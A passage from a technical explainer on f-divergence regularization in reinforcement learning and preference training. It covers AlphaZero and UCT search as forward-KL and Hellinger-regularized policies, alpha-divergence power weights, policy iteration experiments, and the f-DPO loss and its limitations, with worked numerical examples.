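where Q(a) is the current estimate of the move's value, n(a) counts how often the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The first term favours good moves, and the second favours moves that the network likes or the search has neglected. AlphaZero then plays moves in proportion to their visit counts and trains the network to predict those proportions.

Grill and colleagues showed that the visit counts track the forward KL optimum, with the network's probabilities as the reference policy and Q as the reward. The derivation has four steps:

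1. Let v(a) = (1 + n(a))/(K + N) be a move's share of the visits, where K is the number of moves and each move starts with one extra visit. Let β_N = c√N/(K + N). The search then chooses the move with the largest Q(a) + β_N π_θ(a)/v(a).
2. This expression is the derivative of Σ v(a) Q(a) − β_N KL(π_θ‖v) with respect to v(a). Each simulation therefore goes to the move for which an extra visit raises the penalized objective fastest.
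3. At the optimum, the derivatives are equal for all moves. Calling their common value Z* gives the optimal share β_N π_θ(a)/(Z* − Q(a)).
4. The chosen move never has more than its optimal share. Both sets of shares sum to one, so at least one move is at or below its optimum, and the rule selects such a move. Its next visit therefore pushes the counts towards the optimum.

If the optimal shares stay fixed during the search, the error in any share is at most (K − 1)/(K + N).

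In the running example, suppose the search uses the true values of moves A, B and C, which are 0, 1 and 2, from the start, and c = 1. After 100 simulations it has tried A and B twice each and C 96 times, so the shares are 0.0291, 0.0291 and 0.9417. The exact forward KL policy for β_N = 10/103 is 0.0290, 0.0288 and 0.9422, so the approximation is within 0.001 for every move.

As simulations accumulate, the penalty strength β_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies less on the network and more on its own estimates. Inferior moves lose probability at the same slow rate. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that win with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The search never stops playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of plays falls as 1/√N. An older search rule, UCT, corresponds in the same way to the alpha-divergence with α = ½.

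#### Replacing the counts with the formula

With few simulations, visit counts are a crude approximation of the exact policy. Counts from five simulations can't represent a probability of 3%, and when the search discovers a promising move, the counts reflect it only after many more visits. Grill and colleagues therefore computed the exact policy from the values and used it to choose actual moves, to choose moves inside the search, and as the training target for the network. They called the combination ALL.

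They compared ALL with a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game. They tuned the settings for MuZero and did not retune them for ALL, which favours MuZero. On the video game Ms. Pacman, with at most 18 actions and eight runs per method, ALL learned much faster and scored much higher with 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations the two were comparable, and at 50 ALL was only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from the better training target with 5 simulations, and from using the policy inside the search with 50. This last change also replaces a deterministic choice of move with a random one, so the formula may not explain all of the improvement.

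The other tests included simulated robots that learn from camera images, with three runs per method. The final scores were:

| Task | MuZero | ALL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 925 | 941 |
| Walker, stand | 959 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 533 | 644 |
| Cheetah, run | 887 | 882 |

Only one of the four differences is large. The exact policy helps most at small simulation budgets, where the approximation is poor.

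#### A faster search in 2026

The exact policy at a position depends only on the values and the network's probabilities there, not on the visit history. Frankston and Howard used this to redesign the search as RMCTS. It first distributes its simulations over the tree according to the network's probabilities. It then works back from the end of each line to the current position, computing the forward KL policy at every step by Newton's method. Since the tree doesn't depend on the values, the network can evaluate all positions at the same depth in one batch.

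For a single Othello position, this was 6.8 times as fast as the usual search with 32 simulations and 57 times as fast with 2,048. When both methods searched 64 positions at once, as in training, it was 3.1 to 7.3 times as fast. It is faster because it runs in batches, but this means the search can't redirect simulations towards moves that turn out well.

With 256 simulations each, RMCTS lost a 64-game Othello match by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations to its opponent's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took 0.18 seconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds for its opponent. In training, it produced networks of similar quality in about a third of the time.

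Frankston and Howard note that reverse KL would give a simpler formula but suspect that it penalizes the least-favoured moves too much, though they did not test this. The large weights that forward KL allows are probably less dangerous in a search than in RLHF. In a search, a move with an inflated value attracts more simulations, which tend to correct the estimate, whereas a fixed reward model has no such correction.

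### Guarantees for language models

Aminian and colleagues study forward KL in RLHF with one or several reference models. The case of several references reduces to the case of one because a weighted sum of the divergences KL(π_i‖π) equals KL(π̄‖π) plus a constant, where π̄ is the weighted average of the reference policies π_i. The optimal policy is therefore π̄(y) β/(Z* − r(y)). Under reverse KL, a normalized geometric average replaces π̄, so the optimal policy gives a response positive probability only if every reference model does, whereas under forward KL one model is enough.

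They also bound the loss from learning the reward from n human comparisons. The bounds assume that rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, that the true reward function is one of finitely many candidates, and that no weight exceeds a constant for policies close to the reference.

| Shortfall in | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized objective | order 1/n | order 1/√n |
| Mean reward | order 1/√n | order 1/√n |

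For forward KL, the second row requires β = 1/n, so the penalty has to vanish as data accumulates.

The slower rate in the first row may come from the proof rather than from forward KL itself. In an intermediate step, Aminian and colleagues bound the shortfall by the sum over responses of the reward error times the resulting change in probability. With finitely many responses, the forward KL policy changes smoothly with the reward, so the change in probability is proportional to the error. The shortfall is then on the order of the squared error, or 1/n, times a constant that grows with the largest weight.

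That constant is the main difficulty. Under reverse KL, the optimal weights never exceed exp(R/β), however rare a response is. Forward KL has no such limit, even for policies close to the reference. Moving 1% of the probability to a one-in-a-million response barely increases the penalty but gives that response a weight of about 10,000. Aminian and colleagues suggest unbounded rewards as future work. For forward KL, that extension would require restricting the policies further, because otherwise the objective has no maximum.

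## The alpha-divergence family and power weights

Reverse KL, chi-squared and forward KL all belong to one family, the alpha-divergences. A single number α picks out each member through the second derivative of its generator:

f″(t) = t^(α−2).

Integrating twice, with f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = 0, gives

f′(t) = (t^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1),

f(t) = (t^α − αt + α − 1)/(α(α − 1)).

At α = 1 and α = 0 these fractions become 0/0, and their limits are the generators of reverse KL and forward KL, respectively. At α = 2 the generator is ½(t − 1)², which is the chi-squared generator. The expression for f′ is a generalized logarithm. Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, build the family by replacing the logarithm in the derivative of the reverse KL generator with a power function.

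The alpha-divergence between π and π_ref is (Σ π^α π_ref^(1−α) − 1)/(α(α − 1)). Swapping the two policies replaces α with 1 − α, so the divergence is symmetric only at α = ½.

### The power weight

Setting f′(w) equal to s = (r − λ)/β and solving for w gives

w(y) = [1 + (α − 1)(r(y) − λ)/β]^(1/(α−1)).

For α above 1, the bracketed expression is negative when the reward is low enough, and the optimal policy gives those responses zero weight. For α below 1, the exponent is negative, so the weight goes to infinity as the bracketed expression falls to zero. The expression must be strictly positive for every response, which requires λ > r_max − β/(1 − α). Latham and Moharrami give the clipped form for α above 1 and the strictly positive form for α between 0 and 1.

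With α = 2, the weight is the linear rule 1 + (r − λ)/β. With α = 0, it is the hyperbolic rule 1/(1 − (r − λ)/β) = β/(λ + β − r).

At α = 1.5, halfway between reverse KL and chi-squared, the weight is (1 + (r − λ)/(2β))². In the running example with β = 1 and no clipping, the average weight is (1 + (0.5 − λ)/2)² + 0.45/4, where 0.45 is the variance of the reward. Setting this equal to 1 gives λ ≈ 0.616, and A, B and C get probabilities of 0.287, 0.426 and 0.286.

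### Why α = 1 gives the exponential

Let n = 1/(α − 1). The weight is then (1 + s/n)^n, and n goes to plus or minus infinity as α approaches 1 from above or below. The logarithm of the weight is n log(1 + s/n), which tends to s because log(1 + x)/x tends to 1 as x goes to zero. The weight therefore tends to exp(s).

That covers a fixed s, but λ also depends on α. Let λ₁ be the shift for reverse KL. For any ε > 0, the total probability under the exponential weights is above 1 at λ₁ − ε and below 1 at λ₁ + ε. With finitely many responses, both inequalities still hold when α is close enough to 1, so λ lies between these two values. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, λ converges to λ₁ and the whole policy converges to the exponential one.

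### Other numbering systems

Papers index the family in different ways. Belousov and Peters use the α defined above, as do Labbi and colleagues and *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026). f-DPO (Wang and colleagues) and *APO* (2025), two methods for training on human preferences, index the family in the opposite direction. Shun-ichi Amari, who made the family central to the geometry of probability distributions, used an index that is −1 for one KL divergence and 1 for the other.

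Tsallis relative entropy, which comes from statistical physics, uses the same index α but equals α times the alpha-divergence defined here. A Tsallis penalty of strength β is therefore equivalent to an alpha-divergence penalty of strength αβ. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) notes that a version called Tsallis-KL also renumbers the index.

| Convention | Index | Reverse KL | Squared Hellinger | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
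|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used here | α | 1 | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| f-DPO, *APO* | 1 − α | 0 | ½ | 1 | −1 |
| Amari | 1 − 2α | −1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Tsallis | α, divergence times α | 1 | ½ | none | 2 |

Both f-DPO and *APO* keep their index between 0 and 1, so they leave out chi-squared. Some later texts reverse the sign of Amari's index. Any version's index can be converted to the α used here, which is the exponent on the trained policy in the sum of products of powers in that version's definition.

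Papers use different names for the same value of α. Belousov and Peters call α = 1 "KL" and α = 0 "reverse KL", while Deshmukh and colleagues call α = 1 "forward KL".

### How fast the weight rises with reward

Differentiating f′(w) = (r − λ)/β with respect to r, while holding λ fixed, gives f″(w) · dw/dr = 1/β. Since f″(w) = w^(α−2), the slope of the weight is

dw/dr = w^(2−α)/β.

- For chi-squared the slope is constant, 1/β.
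- For reverse KL it is proportional to the weight, w/β.
- For forward KL it is proportional to the square of the weight, w²/β.

In the running example with β = 1, C has a weight of 2.5 under chi-squared, 3.43 under reverse KL and 4.80 under forward KL, so its slopes are 1, 3.43 and 23. If a reward model overrates C by 0.01, C's weight rises by about 0.010, 0.034 and 0.230 before λ adjusts. After λ adjusts, the increases are 0.009, 0.023 and 0.029. The correction is largest for forward KL because C already has almost half of the probability, so λ rises by most of the extra reward. For a very rare response, λ hardly moves at first, so the full slope applies.

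The order reverses for weights below 1. A's weight is about 0.45 under both KL penalties, but its slope is 0.46 under reverse KL and 0.21 under forward KL. Low weights change slowly under forward KL, so poor responses lose their remaining probability slowly as β falls.

Dividing the slope by w gives the relative slope, w^(1−α)/β, which grows with w when α is below 1 and shrinks when α is above 1. No weight can exceed 1/p, where p is the smallest reference probability, so for α between 0 and 1 the factor w^(1−α) is at most p^(α−1). For example, this bound is 1,000 when α = ½ and p is one in a million. Labbi and colleagues use the bound as a constant in their convergence analysis.

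For α above 1, no weight exceeds (1 + (α − 1)R/β)^(1/(α−1)), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, this limit is 121 at α = 1.5, 21 at α = 2 and 6.4 at α = 3, compared with 485 million for reverse KL. Ma and colleagues suggest tuning α to avoid both the flatness of linear weights and the instability of exponential ones, which points to values between 1 and 2.

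When α is above 2, the slope falls as the weight rises. At α = 3 the slope is 1/(βw), so it is largest for responses just above the clipping threshold. Small reward errors therefore change the weights most for responses near that threshold.

### Very large and very negative α

The table shows the optimal policy for the running example at β = 1.

| α | λ | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
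| 101 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.314 | 0.105 | 0.525 |
| 11 | 0.088 | 0.487 | 0.378 | 0.135 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.208 | 0.872 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.950 |
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.287 | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.064 |
| ½ | 0.975 | 0.271 | 0.308 | 0.421 | 1.150 |
| 0 | 1.208 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.480 | 1.208 |
| −1 | 1.521 | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.492 | 1.193 |
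| −9 | 1.900 | 0.445 | 0.238 | 0.317 | 0.872 |
| −99 | 1.990 | 0.569 | 0.286 | 0.144 | 0.575 |

The optimal policy approaches the reference policy as α goes to plus or minus infinity. As α goes to plus infinity, the penalty for any weight above 1 goes to infinity, while the penalty for a weight below 1 goes to zero. The average weight is always 1, so a policy can't lower one weight without raising another, and every weight tends to 1. As α goes to minus infinity, the penalty for any weight below 1 goes to infinity instead, and every weight again tends to 1.

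The two ends differ more clearly at smaller β. At α = 11, the weight of A, the worst response, reaches zero only when β falls to about 0.00125, compared with 0.5 for chi-squared. B and C then have weights of 2.46 and 2.63, so the odds between them are almost unchanged. At α = −9 and β = 1, A and B have similar weights, 0.74 and 0.79, and C gains all the probability they lose.

Belousov and Peters (2017), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, call the first kind of policy ε-elimination and recognize the second as ε-greedy, the standard rule of usually taking the action that looks best and otherwise picking at random. Their summary table lists pure elimination and pure greedy choice as the limits for every β > 0. This is incorrect for a single update with a fixed β, where the limit is the reference policy. These extremes require either a β that shrinks exponentially as the magnitude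 of α grows, or many successive updates that each use the latest policy as the new reference.

In the table, λ also falls from near the highest reward to near the lowest as α rises, which agrees with the limits they derive. They also state that λ is at most the reference policy's mean reward for every α above 1, but the row for α = 1.5 is a counterexample, with λ = 0.616 and a reference mean of 0.5. For α between 1 and 2, the weight is a convex function of the reward, so by Jensen's inequality λ is at least the reference mean.

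### Which rewards allow a finite optimum

With infinitely many possible responses, the penalized objective may have no upper limit. The convex conjugate shows when this happens. For the alpha-divergences it is

f*(s) = ([1 + (α − 1)s]^(α/(α−1)) − 1)/α

wherever the bracket is positive, with the limits exp(s) − 1 at α = 1 and −log(1 − s) at α = 0. For α above 1, f* is flat at −1/α below the clipping point. For α below 1, it is infinite for every s above 1/(1 − α).

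Every policy π satisfies J(π) ≤ λ + β E[f*((r − λ)/β)] for every λ, where the expectation is taken under the reference policy. If this expectation is finite for at least one λ, the objective is bounded above.

Suppose the average is infinite for every λ, and we cap all rewards at n. The best objective for the capped rewards is the lowest value of the bound over λ. For any one cap, the bound goes to infinity as λ moves far up or down, and raising the cap never lowers it. If the lowest values stayed below some number as n grew, the values of λ that achieve them would all lie in one bounded interval. But the bound goes to infinity throughout any such interval as n grows, so the lowest values also go to infinity. Any policy's objective is at least as high with the real rewards as with the capped ones, so the real objective has no upper limit.

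The condition for each α then follows from how fast f* grows:

| α | Growth of f*(s) | Finite optimum if | Does β matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | like s^(α/(α−1)) | the average of max(0, r)^(α/(α−1)) is finite | no |
| 1 | like exp(s) | the average of exp(r/β) is finite | yes |
| Below 1 | infinite above 1/(1 − α) | the reward has an upper limit | no |

The required moment is of order 3 at α = 1.5, order 2 at α = 2 and order 1.5 at α = 3. If the reference policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x^k, a finite optimum requires α > k/(k − 1). The heavy-tailed example used earlier for reverse KL had k = 2. Its variance is infinite, so chi-squared (α = 2) has no finite optimum there either, but α = 3 does. Larger values of α therefore allow heavier tails, but they change the policy less for a given β.

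The condition changes abruptly at α = 1. If the reward is normally distributed, an optimum exists for every β when α = 1 but for no β when α = 0.99. The weights for the two values of α differ by only about 5% when (r − λ)/β is 3. The weight for α = 0.99 is ten times as large when the ratio is 20, and it goes to infinity as the ratio approaches 100. If there are finitely many responses and their rewards lie within a few β of each other, the two policies are almost the same.

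For α between 0 and 1, the trouble arises because the penalty is bounded. A policy that always gives the same response, whose reference probability is p, has a divergence of (p^(1−α) − 1)/(α(α − 1)). *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* points out that this is at most 1/(α(1 − α)) for α in this range. At α = ½, the penalty is therefore at most 4β for any policy, however rare its responses are under the reference policy. If the policy always gives a response with reference probability one in a million, the penalty is about 4β at α = ½, 13.8β under reverse KL and 500,000β under chi-squared.

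For α ≤ 0, the penalty is infinite if the policy gives any response zero probability, but small if the probability is only close to zero. Under forward KL, a policy can follow the reference with probability ε and otherwise give the best response. This loses at most εR in reward and adds a penalty of at most β log(1/ε). Choosing ε = β/R, for β < R, shows that the optimum is within β(1 + log(R/β)) of the highest reward. For R = 2 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.40, and the actual gap in the running example is 0.32.

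If the rewards are bounded but the responses form a continuous range, the objective always has a finite upper limit for α below 1, though reaching it may require a lump of probability at the response with the highest reward. Forward KL needed such a lump when the reward r ran from 0 to 1 with reference density 2(1 − r) and β was 0.25. At α = ½, the weight grows as the inverse square of the distance to the pole, fast enough that no lump is needed for the same density and β. At α = −1, it grows only as the inverse square root, so even a uniform density requires a lump when β is below ½.

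### Squared Hellinger and the UCT search rule

At α = ½ the generator is 2(√t − 1)², and the divergence is 4(1 − Σ √(π π_ref)), a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. With K = λ + 2β, the weight is

w(y) = 4β²/(K − r(y))².

In the running example with β = 1, the probabilities sum to one at K ≈ 2.975:

| Response | K − r | Weight | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.975 | 0.452 | 0.271 |
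| B | 1.975 | 1.026 | 0.308 |
| C | 0.975 | 4.210 | 0.421 |

The mean reward is 1.150, the divergence is 0.350 and the objective is 0.800. B's reward is just above λ = 0.975, so B keeps almost exactly its reference probability. Its probability rises under reverse KL and falls under forward KL.

At α = ½, a response whose reward is Δ below the best has a probability of about 4β² π_ref/Δ² when β is small. Under forward KL, its probability falls only in proportion to β. At β = 0.1, A and B have probabilities of 0.6% and 1.1% at α = ½, compared with 3% each under forward KL.

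UCT, a game-search rule that predates AlphaZero, approximates this policy. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* studies a version that includes a reference policy. At each step the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(π_ref(a) log N/(1 + n(a))),

where the symbols have the same meanings as in AlphaZero's rule. A uniform reference gives back the original rule, with a different constant.

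Let v(a) = (1 + n(a))/(M + N) be the share of visits to a move, with M the number of moves. The second term is then c√(log N/(M + N)) · √(π_ref(a)/v(a)). Up to a constant, this is −βf′(v/π_ref) for α = ½ and

β = (c/2) √(log N/(M + N)).

The factor of ½ arises because the paper's divergence is half the one used here. Each simulation therefore goes to the move with the highest reward minus marginal penalty, which pushes the shares towards the optimum, as in AlphaZero.

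The square in the weight explains why the two search rules visit inferior moves at different rates. Substituting β into 4β² π_ref/Δ² and multiplying by N gives about c² π_ref log N/Δ² visits to an inferior move under UCT, compared with about c π_ref √N/Δ under AlphaZero. With the running example's values, c = 1 and 10,000 simulations, UCT visits A and B between one and three times each, while AlphaZero visits each about 30 times.

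Any other α gives a search rule in the same way. For reverse KL, the added term is a multiple of log(π_ref(a)/(1 + n(a))), and the paper lists no existing algorithm that uses this term.

### Changing α in policy iteration

Belousov and Peters apply the family to control problems, where an action also affects which states come next. They penalize the divergence between joint distributions of states and actions. The new distribution ρ must be consistent with the dynamics, meaning that the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. This adds one Lagrange multiplier V(x) for each state x, and the optimal update is

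ρ(x, a) = ρ₀(x, a) · h((A(x, a) − λ)/β),

where ρ₀ is the distribution under the current policy and A(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[V(x′)] − V(x), with x′ the next state. V has the role of a value function and A that of an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the state's usual outcome. To get the probability of an action in a given state, one divides ρ(x, a) by the total for that state. This division is legitimate because it only turns a joint distribution into a conditional one.

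The algorithm finds V and λ by minimizing λ + β E[f*((A − λ)/β)] under ρ₀, the same bound as before with A in place of the reward. For reverse KL, this means minimizing β log E[exp(A/β)], as in relative entropy policy search. For chi-squared without clipping, the minimum over λ is the mean of A plus its variance divided by 2β. The mean is the current policy's average reward for any V, because the V terms cancel when the state distribution is stationary. Only the variance depends on V, so finding V is a least-squares problem.

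The second step fits a policy network by maximum likelihood, weighting each observed action by h. For the chi-squared divergence, the weight is 1 + (A − E[A])/β, which is linear in the advantage. Belousov and Peters conclude that the common reinforcement learning practice of combining least-squares value fitting with advantage-weighted likelihood corresponds to a chi-squared penalty.

The match holds only if both methods use the same estimates of future reward to fit the value function and no weight needs clipping. The usual algorithms also weight actions by A alone, which is proportional to the chi-squared weight only if β equals the average reward. This difference does not affect the first gradient step from the current policy, because adding a constant to every weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it does matter over many steps on the same data. The result is therefore most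 convincing for small updates, where every smooth f-divergence behaves like chi-squared anyway.

#### Bandits

Their first experiments use bandits, problems with a single state in which each action, or arm, gives a noisy reward. In one, 10 arms had values drawn from a standard normal distribution, the starting policy was uniform and β was fixed at 2. Over repeated updates, the policy eliminated the bad arms one by one when α was large and positive, but concentrated on the best arm and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others when α was large and negative. With α of 1 or more, the policy could take a long time to settle on one of the two best arms.

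A second test measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. It used 20 arms, a reward variance of 0.5 and a policy update every 20 steps. β started at 1 and shrank by a fifth after each update. On average over 400 runs, values of α from 0 to 2 did about as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, after around 400 steps. Extreme values did worse. With large negative α, the policy often settled early on the wrong arm, and with large positive α, it sometimes eliminated the best one. The best α was slightly negative for short runs and between 0 and 2 for longer ones.

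#### Grid worlds

The control tests covered three small environments: a chain of eight states (800 samples per update), a walk along a cliff (1,500) and a slippery frozen lake (2,000). Negative α improved fastest at first, but values between 0 and 1 later overtook it. With α above 1, results varied widely between runs, because one underestimate could set a good action's probability to zero, and later updates could not raise it again. With α = 10, some runs never reached the optimum. On the frozen lake, α = ½ did better than either KL divergence. Belousov and Peters recommend values between 0 and 1.

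They also found that moving from α = 3 to 4 could change learning much more than moving from −3 to −2, even though the divergences are mirror images around α = ½.

These results support avoiding extreme α, but they are weaker evidence for choosing among moderate values. Each environment used the same β schedule for all values of α, but a given β produces updates of very different sizes depending on α. In the running example at β = 1, the mean reward rises by 0.71 at α = 0 and by only 0.15 at α = 11. Some of the differences may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the shape of the weights. A fairer test would tune β separately for each α.

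Deshmukh and colleagues have a computational reason to prefer α below 0 or above 1. Their method optimizes the log-ratio y = log w and sets an upper limit on the divergence instead of subtracting a penalty. In terms of y, the divergence is (E[exp(αy)] − 1)/(α(α − 1)), with the average taken under the current policy. The exponential is convex and the factor 1/(α(α − 1)) is positive for these α, so the limit defines a convex set. When α is between 0 and 1, the factor is negative and the set need not be convex. All of their experiments use α = 2, so their reported gains over standard methods are not evidence about which α works best.

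## Recovering the reward from the policy, and the mix of chi-squared and KL

The general solution turns rewards into weights, but the same equation also works in the other direction. For every response with positive probability,

r(y) = β f′(w(y)) + λ,

so a policy and its reference determine the reward up to one constant per prompt. In the running example with chi-squared and β = 1, the optimal weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Since f′(w) = w − 1, the formula gives −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and adding λ = 0.5 returns the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

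The formula applies to any policy with positive probabilities, even one that wasn't obtained by maximizing a reward. Huang and colleagues prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that any such policy is optimal for its own implied reward, βf′(w). This reward depends on f, as the table shows for the trial policy from the first section, which has weights of 0.5, 1 and 4. The table uses β = 1 and sets B's reward to zero.

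| Divergence | Implied reward, up to a constant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log w | −0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Forward KL | −1/w | −1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared | w | −0.50 | 0 | 3.00 |

### From preferences to a policy

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to give each one a number. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects these choices to rewards. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

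exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. With the rewards of the running example, people would prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues note one way to derive the model. Add independent random noise with a Gumbel distribution to each reward, and assume that the person picks the response with the higher total.

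Standard RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. They then use reinforcement learning to maximize that reward minus a penalty. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two stages. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. Under reverse KL, the reward is β log w plus β log Z. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. That leaves the loss

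−log σ(β log w(y₊) − β log w(y₋)).

The policy is the only unknown in this loss, so we can minimize the loss by ordinary supervised training. Each pair requires the probabilities of its two responses under the policy and the reference model, but no separate reward model or new samples from the policy.

Wang and colleagues generalized the method to f-DPO by replacing the logarithm with f′:

−log σ(β f′(w(y₊)) − β f′(w(y₋))).

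Here λ cancels in the same way, so training requires neither λ nor the weight function h. The cancellation depends on λ being a shift. If the solution instead divided h by an unknown quantity, that quantity would end up inside f′ and remain in the loss.

### Why the method excludes clipping

The inversion fails for responses with zero probability. In the clipped chi-squared solution for β = 0.4, where λ = 0.65, the formula recovers the rewards of B and C. For A, which has zero probability, it gives 0.4 × (−1) + 0.65 = 0.25, the clipping threshold τ, instead of A's reward of 0.

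Minimizing the chi-squared version of the loss therefore gives the wrong policy. To match the true preferences exactly, A would need a weight of −0.25. If people compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, minimizing the loss gives B and C probabilities of about 0.578 and 0.422, instead of the optimal 0.5625 and 0.4375. The error is small here, but it depends on how often people compare each pair.

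This is why Wang and colleagues require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences with alpha between 0 and 1 qualify, but chi-squared doesn't, because its f′ is finite at zero. Total variation doesn't qualify either, because its f′ takes only two values, so any two implied rewards are either equal or β apart.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found exactly when the f-DPO loss follows from the penalized problem. Suppose that f is continuous but not necessarily convex, and that f′ is continuous for t > 0 and has a limit at zero, finite or infinite. The loss then follows if and only if that limit is −∞. For convex generators, these are the divergences that cannot clip.

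### The f-DPO experiments of 2023

Wang and colleagues first tested f-DPO by training GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, to continue IMDB film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier provided the reward. They compared f-DPO at β = 0.1 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, which they ran at four penalty strengths. Although PPO was trained directly on the classifier's reward, f-DPO achieved higher rewards for a given divergence from the reference.

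PPO became unstable when the program subtracted a Jensen–Shannon or forward KL penalty from the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalties, which makes it hard to learn to predict future rewards. When a response is a hundredth as likely under the policy as under the reference, the subtracted term is about 64β for Jensen–Shannon and 461β for forward KL. Reverse KL instead adds only 4.6β to the reward.

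A more basic problem is probably that PPO treats the penalty as a fixed part of the reward and ignores how it changes with the policy. This is harmless for reverse KL, where the ignored part averages to zero, but not for the other divergences. Suppose the policy has cut a response to a tenth of its reference probability. The correct gradient of the forward KL penalty raises that probability. Subtracting the penalty from the reward instead takes away 23β, which pushes the probability down further. This explanation fits Shah and colleagues' finding that training collapsed with the K3 estimator in the reward. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a second version of PPO, in which they differentiated the penalty separately, did better than the first for Jensen–Shannon, forward KL and the alpha-divergences.

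Wang and colleagues next trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness (HH). To measure diversity, they sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. The last column of the table shows the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. The table uses this report's α, which is one minus the α used by Wang and colleagues.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct pairs of words |
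|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Accuracy is presumably the share of held-out pairs for which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response, as in the standard DPO code. All six values are multiples of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by one pair, and the policy trained with forward KL ranked 139 pairs correctly, which is not clearly better than the 128 expected from guessing.

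A policy trained with the forward KL loss can stay diverse because it has learned little and remains close to its reference. This could explain the results that Wang and colleagues read as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has cut the rejected response's probability to a hundredth of its reference value while leaving the preferred response's probability unchanged. The difference in implied reward is then 0.1 × (100 − 1) = 9.9, so the loss for that pair is almost zero and training on it almost stops. Under reverse KL the difference is only 0.46, and training continues. The exact forward KL optimum, however, is not especially diverse at small β, since it gives C 94% of the probability at β = 0.1.

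The ranking also changed with the test. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged answers to open-ended questions, the Jensen–Shannon policy beat the reverse KL policy. The f-DPO policies matched or beat those from PPO.

Wang and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β. They proved an upper bound on this increase that depends on the policy's divergence from the original model. If the original model is well calibrated, a policy that stays close to it will be too.

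### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

The penalized optimum minimizes the f-DPO loss if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the network can represent the optimum, and the data contain enough comparisons to connect all responses. Real datasets often contain only two responses per prompt.

Suppose people compare only B and C. Under reverse KL with β = 1, the optimal policy gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, and it predicts these comparisons perfectly. A policy with probabilities of 0.900, 0.052 and 0.048 predicts them equally well, because the ratio of C's weight to B's is the same. The loss doesn't contain A's probability, so only the network's starting point and structure determine how much probability A gets.

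Having few comparisons per pair causes another problem. If people compared B and C only once and chose C, the loss keeps falling as C's implied reward rises further above B's. In the limit, B's probability goes to zero for any β. In practice, training stops before this happens.

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one, an effect called likelihood displacement. Pipano and colleagues show that the same f-DPO loss also follows from a problem whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. When f is t log t, which has its minimum at t = 1/e, solutions to this restricted problem cut every response in the data to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, if some other response has at least as high a reward. They recommend choosing an f whose minimum is at 1 or higher.

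That criterion cannot distinguish good losses from bad ones, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves the minimum of f without changing the divergence or the loss. For example, the generator t log t − t + 1 has its minimum at 1 and meets the criterion, yet it produces exactly the DPO loss.

SquaredPO uses the non-convex generator ½(log t)², whose derivative is (log t)/t. In the experiments of the paper that introduced it, SquaredPO reduced displacement. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. But the derivative peaks at t = e, so raising a response's probability beyond about 2.7 times its reference probability lowers its implied reward.

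### f-GRPO uses f for something else

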